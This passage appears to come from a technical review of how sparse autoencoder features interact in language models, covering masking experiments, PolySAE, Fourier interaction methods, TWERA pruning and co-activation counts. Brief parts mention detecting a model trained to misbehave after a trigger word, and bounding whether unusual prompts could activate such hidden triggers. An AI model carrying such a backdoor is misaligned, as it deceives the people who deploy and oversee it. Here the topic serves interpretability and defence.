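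### What pairs add

Across the 18 settings, adding pairs raised the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on the test masks from 0.978 to 0.996. If one used the approximation to choose the test mask with the highest output, the average loss from choosing wrongly fell from 2.7% of the output's range to 0.5%. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples predicted the ranking less well in every setting, so the improvement isn't just due to the pairwise approximation having 120 more coefficients.

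R_2, the amount left after accounting for pairs, is harder to estimate. The estimate varies between sets of masks, as we saw earlier, and it changed by about a fifth when the number of masks used for fitting rose from 224 to 256.

We can roughly correct for most of the effect of the number of masks. If the unexplained part behaves like random noise, a least-squares fit of k coefficients to M masks inflates the error on new masks by a factor of about (M−1)/(M−k−1). A pairwise fit has k = 137.

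| Masks for fitting | Estimated R_2 | Inflation factor | Corrected R_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 7.2 | 0.42% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.5 | 0.43% |
| 224 | 1.10% | 2.6 | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.2 | 0.42% |

The corrected values barely change, which suggests that fitting error caused nearly all of the decline. If so, interactions among three or more features account for less than half a percent of the variance at these layers. The first-order fit has 17 coefficients, so its residuals are only about 7% too high. In most settings, pairs reportedly recover between 63% and 87% of what single effects leave unexplained. The correction would raise a reported 73% to about 87%.

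### Earlier layers and more features

The residuals are much larger further from the output. For copying, factual recall and indirect objects, R_1 was between 11% and 28% at layer 8 or 9 of the three models. It fell towards the later layers in eight of nine comparisons, all except copying in Llama. The random mixtures showed the same fall in eight of nine, so part of it is probably because fewer layers remain. Higher-order interactions also matter more in earlier layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, single effects missed 27% of the variance in factual recall, and pairs recovered less than half of that.

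R_1 also depends on the number of masked features. In Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 features to 20 raised R_1 from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers and from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying. Adding features increases the number of pairs per feature, but the added features are weaker because the experimenters rank them by strength.

Across six autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, R_1 had correlations between 0.27 and 0.43 with how often the additive approximation got the direction of an effect wrong. The autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations had almost no relation to how often this happened.

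### From masked prompts to rare firing

These residuals are weak evidence of how much of the variance on text comes from interactions. All 16 features are already active on the prompt, and each mask keeps about eight of them, so the experiment measures how features interact given that they have fired together. The check at a keep rate of 0.75 uses inputs closer to the original prompt, but that rate is no closer to the natural firing rate.

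Suppose all the features in the dictionary interacted as strongly, relative to their single effects, as the 16 masked features do. By the earlier comparison, the ratio of pairwise to single-effect variance would then be about 27 times as high on text with L = 100 as under the masks. A residual of 2% under the masks would mean that pairs supply about 35% of the variance on text, and a residual of 8% would mean that they supply about 70%.

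These figures are probably too high because the experiment uses the strongest features. Weaker features should interact less relative to their single effects if the model is reasonably smooth.

The experiment also covers few of the possible pairs. A thousand prompts with 120 pairs each give at most 120,000 different pairs, while even a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 130 million. The experiment leaves out pairs that never fire together on the prompts, so it could miss a strong interaction between two such features.

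### Switching on directions that text did not activate

Ma and colleagues also tested adding features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, which are feature directions added to the activation to improve the model's answers. Each belongs to a different layer, from 12 to 30. They tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

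Here single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Correcting for fitting error as before would lower the 39% to about 28%. Adding pairs increased the test error in five of the 14 subjects, including law.

These results don't establish that features interact much more when text has not activated them, because the two experiments also measure different outputs. One counts a question as correct only if the right option has the highest logit, and this threshold creates interactions even if the effects of the directions add up perfectly in the logits. A fair comparison would measure logits in both experiments.

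### Interactions inside the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, study interactions in the reconstruction of the activation vector. An ordinary decoder adds up one direction per feature, so it cannot represent any interactions. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but gives the decoder extra terms for pairs and triples:

â = b + Σ_i z_i a_i + λ_2 Σ_{i,j} z_i z_j b_ij + λ_3 Σ_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k g_ijk,

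where z_i is the strength of feature i, the vectors a_i, b_ij and g_ijk are directions, and training sets the weights λ_2 and λ_3. In one of their examples, a feature for "star" and a feature for "coffee" together add a direction for Starbucks.

With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many to learn a direction for each independently. PolySAE instead builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared ones, typically 64. Each feature has one number for each shared direction, and a pair's weight on that direction is the product of its two features' numbers. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add only about 3% to the parameter count.

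Koromilas and colleagues trained such dictionaries for four language models with three kinds of autoencoder. They tested how well the single most relevant feature could classify texts, for example by language or news topic. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8%. The gain was over ten points for GPT-2 Small and between one and five for Gemma 2 2B.

However, the decoder with the extra terms had slightly higher reconstruction error than the ordinary decoder in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower error in three. We would expect the error to fall if activations contained many products of features that a linear decoder can't capture. The extra terms seem to change which concepts the features represent more than how accurately the decoder reconstructs the activation.

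Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether the learned interactions merely reflect which features fire together. The size of each pair term, computed from the decoder's weights, had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both features fired. For an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance between feature strengths had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts, which is expected because covariance largely measures co-occurrence.

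The low correlation shows that the pair terms don't just restate how often features fire together, but it doesn't show that the data support each term. Because all pairs share 64 directions, PolySAE assigns a term even to two features that have never fired together. This is a small problem at the width used in the paper, where two independent features with average firing rates would fire together about 4,600 times in the 300 million training tokens for GPT-2 Small. In the running example, with p = 0.0001, the same amount of text would contain about three joint firings per pair, so most pair terms would be extrapolations from other pairs.

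In PolySAE, about 292,000 of the 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features had a non-negligible pair term. A language model scored 70,000 of these pairs on whether the combined meaning matched the meanings of the two features, and 12% scored above 0.9. In a steering test with 27 combined concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than ordinary directions did for 21 of the concepts. But this test added only the two single-feature directions, a_i + a_j, without the pair term, so it supports the quality of the features but not of the interactions.

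None of these measurements test whether features interact in the model's behaviour. An activation can be an exact sum of features even when a later layer computes the AND of those features. A pair term for Starbucks also disappears if the dictionary gains a Starbucks feature, even though the language model hasn't changed.

### Removing features and reading the sign

Some experiments remove two or three features from an unmodified input and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The results are easy to misread because every feature starts out on. If the output is an AND of two features, removing either one turns the output off, so removing both has a smaller effect than the sum. If the output is an OR, removing one does nothing and removing both turns the output off, so the joint effect is larger than the sum.

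In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed the two features most specific to French from Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, removing both raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive. The pattern on French text is that of an OR, in which each feature can partly replace the other, although Deng and colleagues call the features synergistic. The loss function may also contribute, because it rises increasingly fast as the correct token's logit falls.

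*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model of gene activity. When the experimenters removed three features at once, 94% of the significant effects on later features were smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each feature alone, and 0.14% were larger. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features together, but such a gate is an AND, and removing its inputs would produce these smaller effects.

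*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how features contribute to individual neurons. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders with one set of features for many layers. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. At an average neuron, the largest contribution from a single feature was only 30% of the total size of all contributions. Keeping just that feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Adding a training penalty on the other contributions raised this to 63%.

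This measure captures overlap, which makes interaction possible but does not guarantee it. If several features push a neuron in the same direction and it stays in the linear part of its range, their effects add and the features do not interact. The measure may still be useful for finding unusual computations. In a model that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger word, the trigger token scored higher on it than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers.

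### Interactions between words

Fourier methods are most developed for prompts, with the words as the switches. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles up to about 1,000 words or sentences by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. It uses structured sets of masks that combine many coefficients into sums. If a sum contains just one large coefficient, flipping certain inputs changes its sign in a pattern that depends on the set of inputs the coefficient corresponds to. An error-correcting code recovers that set from the pattern.

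The merging requires products of basis functions to be basis functions themselves, which holds only at p = 1/2, so the method doesn't carry over directly to rare features. Kang and colleagues don't estimate on/off coefficients directly because the on/off basis is not orthogonal, and small errors in the outputs can therefore become large errors in the coefficients. They recommend estimating the Fourier coefficients first and then converting them.

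For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by fitting a set of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and computing the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set, even for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, which have at least 32,000 pairs of words.

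ProxySPEX works because the large coefficients tend to be nested. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one word did too. Part of this nesting comes from the uniform measure, under which an AND of any size has coefficients of equal magnitude on all its non-empty subsets. When features are rare, an AND of two features has much smaller coefficients on the single features than on the pair. A search that builds up from single features may therefore work well on masked prompts but miss the same interaction on text.

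Butler and colleagues also used attention heads as the switches and accuracy on a history quiz as the output. Interactions made up a larger share of the weight in deeper layers of Llama-3.1 8B, whereas the residuals for sparse autoencoder features usually fell with depth. The two results don't conflict, because the experiments used different units (heads and features) and different outputs (accuracy and logits).

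Other researchers use on/off coefficients for words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a small number of these coefficients can reproduce a model's output on all maskings of a prompt. The method splits the output into a part made of ANDs and a part made of ORs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes how to choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. Splitting the output can shorten the list of terms considerably, because an OR of ten words is one OR term but 1,023 on/off terms.

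| Source | Switches or inputs | Output | Distribution of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 16 strongest features on a prompt | Logits | Each kept with probability 1/2, or 0.65 and 0.75 in checks |
| Koromilas and colleagues | Strengths of all features | Reconstructed activation | Ordinary text |
| Deng and colleagues | Two features for one language | Loss | All other features left in place |
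| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Feature contributions at a neuron | Overlap at the neuron | Children's stories |
| Kang and colleagues | Words or sentences | Logit or probability of the original answer | Structured masks, half of the inputs kept on average |
| Butler and colleagues | Words, sentences, image patches or attention heads | Model score or accuracy | Each kept with probability 1/2 |
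| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | Words | Prediction score | Alternating differences over masks, with no probabilities |

Only two of the experiments in the table use ordinary text, and neither measures how the model's output depends on combinations of features. No experiment in the table estimates the p-biased weights of a logit at the features' natural firing rates.

### Pairs of features on different tokens

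Most of these measurements cover features that are active on the same token, but attention also lets features on different tokens interact. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. If each vector is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, uses this expansion to explain an attention head that finds rhymes. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

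The attribution graphs in the Transformer Circuits Thread leave these interactions out. Each graph traces how features affect one another on a single prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed so that the effects are linear. As a later discussion in the Thread points out, the graph therefore can't show why the model attended where it did.

Rarity is less of an obstacle when features interact through attention. If a token has 1,000 others before it, the second feature could have fired on any of them, so attention can combine two independent features about 1,000 times as often as they fire on the same token.

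## How many interactions would have to be listed

A list of interactions for the running example could need anywhere from a few thousand entries to more than 10^17, depending on what the list is for. The example has a million features, with about 100 active on each token. The table counts pairs and triples in four ways, assuming that features fire independently.

| What we count | Pairs | Triples |
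|---|---|---|
| Every possible set | 5 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Sets active on a token with exactly 100 features on | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| Sets that fire at least once in 10^9 tokens | over 99.99% of pairs | 0.1% of triples |
| Sets with an interaction of at least 1, for an output with variance 1 | at most 10^8 | at most 10^12 |

In a billion tokens, a given pair fires together ten times on average. The chance that it never does is e^−10, which still leaves about 23 million pairs unseen. A given triple fires together 0.001 times on average, so 99.9% of triples never appear. The other 0.1% are 170 trillion triples, nearly all of which appear exactly once.

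The fourth count depends on the function, but Parseval's identity limits it. The squared Fourier coefficients add up to the variance, and a pair with rescaled coefficient I contributes about p²I², or 10^−8 I². So if a logit has variance 1, at most about 10^8 pairs can have a rescaled coefficient of 1 or more. At p = 1/2, each such pair would contribute at least 1/16, so at most 16 pairs could.

A logit can reach the limit for rare features. This happens, for example, if 100 million randomly chosen pairs each have a random coefficient of +1 or −1 and every other set has a coefficient of zero. The variance is then about 1, although a token activates only one of those pairs on average.

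### What correlation does to the counts

Real features that respond to the same text tend to fire together. As an extreme case, suppose the dictionary covers 1,000 equally common topics with 1,000 features each. Every token belongs to one topic. Each feature of that topic fires independently with probability 0.1, and features of other topics stay off. Each feature still fires on one token in 10,000, and an average token still has 100 active features.

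The number of possible sets stays the same. The number of active pairs on a token hardly changes either, because its average depends on correlation only through the variance of N, the number of active features:

average number of active pairs = (L² − L + Var(N)) / 2.

This average is 5,000 for independent features and 4,995 with topics. Even if N had a standard deviation of 30 instead of about 10, the average would rise only to 5,400.

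The sets that appear in a corpus change much more. Only features of the same topic fire together, which leaves 500 million pairs (one in 1,000) and 1.7 × 10^11 triples (one in a million). Each of these triples fires about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. The list of observed triples is therefore 1,000 times shorter than for independent features, and there is enough text to estimate all but the weakest interactions on the list.

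Correlation also lowers the limit on the number of strong interactions between features of the same topic. Two such features fire together 1,000 times as often as independent ones, so an interaction between them contributes far more variance. A logit with variance 1 can have at most about 120,000 same-topic pairs with an interaction of 1 or more. Features of different topics never fire together in ordinary text, so the variance on that text doesn't limit the number of strong interactions between them.

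Real dictionaries probably fall between these two cases, since Clarke and colleagues found that many pairs fire together less often than chance and some more often.

### Counting the pairs that fire together

To find which pairs of features fire together in a corpus, we can run the model on each token, list the active features, and add 1 to a counter for every pair of them. With N tokens, this takes about N × L²/2 additions, or 5 × 10^12 for a billion tokens. That is 5,000 additions per token, far fewer than the roughly eight billion arithmetic operations a model with four billion parameters needs to process a token. Counting triples takes about N × L³/6 additions, or 1.7 × 10^14 for a billion tokens.

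Memory is the bigger problem. At four bytes per counter, the pairs need two terabytes. Storing only the pairs that occur doesn't help if features are independent, because nearly every pair occurs. With the 1,000 topics, storing only those pairs reduces the table to about six gigabytes, including the names of the two features in each pair.

We can also use less memory by taking more time. We save the list of active features for each token, which takes about 400 gigabytes for a billion tokens, then go through the lists 20 times and count a different twentieth of the pairs each time, with 100 gigabytes of counters. This doesn't make it practical to count the independent triples. A table of the 170 trillion that occur would take about two petabytes, and almost every count in it would be 1.

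*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) writes the same procedure as a matrix product. Let X have a row for each piece of text and a column for each feature, with a 1 where the feature is present. The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX are the pair counts, and the diagonal entries are the number of pieces that contain each feature. The paper first uses sentences as the pieces of text and counts a feature as present if its strongest activation in the sentence exceeds that feature's threshold. It then combines sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

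In longer pieces of text, features on different tokens can also interact through attention, which makes the list of pairs much longer. If features are independent, a sentence of 20 tokens would contain about 2,000 different features and two million pairs, compared with 100,000 pairs on the same token. The paper keeps the problem manageable by selecting the relevant features before counting.

The total count says very little about which pairs fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, varied the width and the number of active features in TopK autoencoders. The average frequency with which a pair fired together closely followed

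k(k−1) / (n(n−1)),

where n includes only features that fire at all. For 16,384 features with 40 active, this is about six tokens in a million. But a TopK autoencoder with exactly k active features has this average whether its features fire almost independently or in tight clusters.

A few unusual tokens can also distort the counts. Clarke and colleagues found that the marker at the start of each text made many features in Gemma 2 2B fire together, so they excluded such special tokens.

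### Pruning by count and by weight

The simplest way to shorten the list is to include only sets of features that fire together at least a minimum number of times. Database researchers developed efficient methods for this, called frequent-itemset mining, to find products that shoppers often buy together. These methods use the fact that a set can't occur more often than any of its subsets, so we first drop the features that fire too rarely, then count pairs of the remaining features, and then count only those triples whose three pairs all reached the minimum.

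Suppose we require a pair of features to fire together at least 30 times in a billion tokens. If all features were independent, only about 125,000 of the 500 billion pairs would pass. Same-topic pairs fire together about 10,000 times each, so they would all pass. A minimum count therefore separates same-topic pairs very well from pairs that fire together by chance.

However, it removes rare pairs no matter how strongly they interact. We also can't prune by interaction strength with the same shortcut. In an AND of three features, each pair has an on/off coefficient of zero, so dropping triples whose pairs don't interact would miss the AND.

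Researchers also prune links between features by weight. Clarke and colleagues set a cut-off on Jaccard similarity, while *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* keeps each feature's strongest neighbours. Keeping 20 neighbours for each of a million features gives at most 20 million links, whatever the corpus contains. But these weights measure how often features occur together, so a strong link may have no effect on the model's output.

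Costa and Tolooshams weight each pair of features by multiplying the overlap of their decoder directions, how often they fire together, and the average product of their strengths when they do. A frequent weak pair and a rare strong pair can have the same weight, so they recommend looking at the three factors separately. The weight describes the reconstructed activation and doesn't show what later layers do with it.

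Pairs of features that rarely fire together can still add up to a large total. In autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, an average pair fired together on only about six tokens in a million, but the positive and negative pair terms together were about 40% to 50% as large as the average squared length of the reconstruction.

### Discarding connections that text never uses

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses co-activation to prune the connections between features in different layers. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately). Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.

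The direct connection from a source feature s to a later target feature t has a fixed virtual weight, V_st. It is the dot product of the target's encoder direction with the sum of the directions the source writes in between. On any token, the source adds V_st times its activation to the target's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already separated connections into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't.

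A virtual weight is the effect of a single feature on another, not an interaction in the sense used here. Even a list of these weights is very long, because every feature is also an output. Ten million features have about 5 × 10^13 pairs. If we also listed the interaction of every pair of source features on every target, the number of entries would grow with the cube of the dictionary's size.

Most of these weights may be useless. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some overlap and a non-zero weight. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

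They therefore multiply each weight by a statistic measured on text. If z_s and z_t are the strengths of the two features, the expected residual attribution is

ERA = V_st × E[z_s, counted only when z_t > 0],

and the target-weighted version is

TWERA = V_st × E[z_s z_t] / E[z_t].

Both scores are zero for two features that never fire together, however large V_st is. Sorting by TWERA gave a much more interpretable list for the game feature. Many unrelated features dropped out, while another feature for saying a game's name and one for ultimate frisbee remained.

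To check how common the problem is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features of an 18-layer model and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Many connections joined features that never fired together. This was true even of a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The largest dictionary for this model has ten million features, with 88 active on average. Two independent features with the average firing rate would fire together about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens, so about 99% of such pairs would have a count of zero. The sampled features probably fire more often than average, since they all took part in solving addition problems. However, Ameisen and colleagues warn that their sample may have missed tokens where a connection matters.

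TWERA has two other weaknesses. Some connections with tiny virtual weights get high scores just because their features often fire together. And if one feature reliably keeps another off, the two never fire together, so the score is zero even though the connection is important.

Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by studying only addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of these prompts. For the 18-layer model, they show the connections among 2,931 features, which form about four million pairs. Most of these connections are interpretable.

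### Later versions of this pruning

Researchers at Anthropic have continued to use TWERA. *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a test with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where suppressing only one feature in each group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.381 when it was also given the later features with the highest TWERA scores. A short list of connections therefore helps, but most of the uncertainty remains.

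In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared several ways to find the weights that matter using little compute, including size, average effect and frequency of use. They used small artificial networks because the more principled methods require work on all n² weights, and they expect that dictionaries may eventually need billions of features. In one network, the features formed two groups that were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. A weight can therefore be large because text never uses it, so it doesn't increase the training loss.

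*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tested the idea on a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out the weights between its tokens, positions, features and logits gives about 331 million weights. The largest weight for the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

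Turner and colleagues ranked all the weights by how much they change the model's output on text. Deleting the lowest 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats but still left about 50 million weights. They estimate that 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights comes from about 2.4% of all weights. That is about eight million weights, nearly three times as many numbers as the original model contains.

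This is the closest thing to a measurement of the fourth count in a real language model, although it concerns single effects. Raising the threshold removes many weights with little loss, but it doesn't produce a list anyone could read. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is to choose better features rather than to find a better way to rank the weights.

Another option is to build in sparsity during training. The developer of one such method says in a LessWrong discussion, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, that two features are either connected or not, so nobody has to choose a cut-off afterwards. Turner and colleagues caution that when another researcher trained a model to have sparse weights, the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could misrepresent what the model computed.

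### When a short table is enough

Rarity helps most when an output depends on only a small part of the dictionary. Suppose the output depends on 1,000 features, each with p = 0.0001. On average, 0.1 of them are on. A table of the output when all 1,000 are off, plus the change from switching on each feature alone, has 1,001 entries. It is exact unless two or more of the features are on, which happens on only 0.47% of tokens.

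If we add all 499,500 pairs, the table can fail only when three or more features are on, which happens on 0.015% of tokens. This is true however strong the interactions are and however the output combines its inputs.

These percentages are low partly because all 1,000 features are off on 90% of tokens. Among tokens with at least one feature on, the table of single effects can fail on 4.9%, and the table with pairs on 0.16%. These rates can be much higher when features are correlated. If the 1,000 features all belong to one topic in the earlier example, they are all off on 99.9% of tokens, but about 100 are on whenever the topic comes up. Both tables then fail on nearly every token where any feature is on.

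With independent features, the argument stops working as the output reads more of the dictionary:

| Features the output reads | Average number on | Tokens where single effects can fail | Tokens where pairs can fail | Entries up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.47% | 0.015% | 500,501 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 26% | 8% | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.95% | 99.7% | 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically all | practically all | 500 billion |

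For an output that depends on the whole dictionary, the chance that at most two features are on is about 10^−40. To guarantee an exact answer on 99% of tokens, we would have to list every set of up to about 124 features, which is more than 10^536 entries.

### Cutting off a table for the whole dictionary

That calculation shows only that rarity no longer guarantees an exact table. If the logit is additive, a million single effects still describe it exactly. The error of a shorter table depends on how strong the interactions are.

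The number of interactions we have to list also depends on which coefficients we put in the table. For example, the OR of all million features should output 1 on a token with exactly 100 features on. If we use the on/off coefficients and stop at single effects, we get 100. Stopping at pairs gives 100 − 4,950 = −4,850, and stopping at triples gives 156,850. Each order overcorrects the one before, and the sum reaches 1 only after we include all 100 orders.

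The on/off coefficients describe behavior near the state with every feature off, which is far from real tokens. The p-biased Fourier coefficients avoid this problem because they describe behavior around the average token. This OR is almost always on, so its first p-biased coefficient is nearly 1, and no others need to be listed.

The mean squared error of a Fourier table that stops at order d is exactly the weight above degree d. Earlier, we assumed that the typical coefficient at each order is r times the one before, with random signs. For L = 100 and r = 0.1, a table of single effects misses 42% of the variance, adding pairs reduces this to 13%, and adding triples reduces it to 3%. If r is 1, a table up to triples misses nearly all of the variance.

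We don't know r for a real logit. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* found that pairwise effects recover much of what single effects miss, but it masked features that were already active together.

### Whether rarity makes listing easier

People who expect rarity to help and people who expect it to hurt usually have different uses for the list in mind.

| Use of the list | Sets that matter | Effect of rarity |
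|---|---|---|
| Keeping the average error low | Those that contribute most of the variance | Helps if few relevant features are on at once |
| Explaining one token | Those among its active features | Helps |
| Ruling out a combination | All possible sets | Hurts |

The argument that rarity helps with average error is strongest for outputs that depend on few features, because nearly all the possible combinations are then so rare that leaving them out adds almost no average error. But the average error can be small even when an approximation is wrong every time the output is on. For an AND of three features at p = 0.0001, always guessing zero fails in this way with a mean squared error of only 10^−12. A table of single effects and pairs would capture six-sevenths of the variance of the same AND at p = 1/2, but only 0.03% at p = 0.0001.

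Rarity helps most clearly when we explain a single token. We can ignore every set that contains an inactive feature, which reduces 500 billion pairs to 4,950. That is still too many to read, and the full graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw for one prompt can have millions of connections because they cover several tokens and layers. By default, their pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. In one example, a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70 on a measure of how completely it accounts for the most important inputs, and a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

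We can't simply combine such explanations into a general list, though, because Li and Subramani found that most of the neurons in one example's circuit don't recur across the task. Even a simple output can depend on different terms on different tokens, as the sparse juntas that Dinur and colleagues describe do.

Ruling out a combination is much harder. After a billion tokens of independent features, we have seen more than 99.99% of all pairs, but about one new token in five still contains a pair we have never seen. A new token also contains about 167,000 triples, and we have never seen 99.9% of them. Even when we have seen a pair, ten joint firings can reveal only a fairly strong interaction.

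Correlation helps less here than in the other two uses. In the topics example, we would soon see every combination that ordinary text produces, but someone trying to make a model misbehave can write text that mixes topics in ways the corpus never did. The same problem affects pruning by co-activation. A positive connection between two features that never fire together in the corpus makes no difference there, but an unusual prompt might activate both. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

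We can sometimes rule out combinations without listing them. Suppose a later feature adds up its inputs and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. We can multiply each of its million virtual weights by the source feature's maximum strength and add up the 100 largest products. If the total is below the threshold, no combination of 100 or fewer features can make the later feature fire.

This bound has to include the interference weights. Turner and colleagues found that the weights from one token to the logits were roughly normally distributed. If the million weights here were also normal with mean zero, and all maximum strengths were equal, the 100 largest would add up to about 400 standard deviations. A random set of 100 would usually add up to between −20 and 20 standard deviations. The bound could therefore rule out a trigger only if the threshold were far above anything that ordinary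 text produces.
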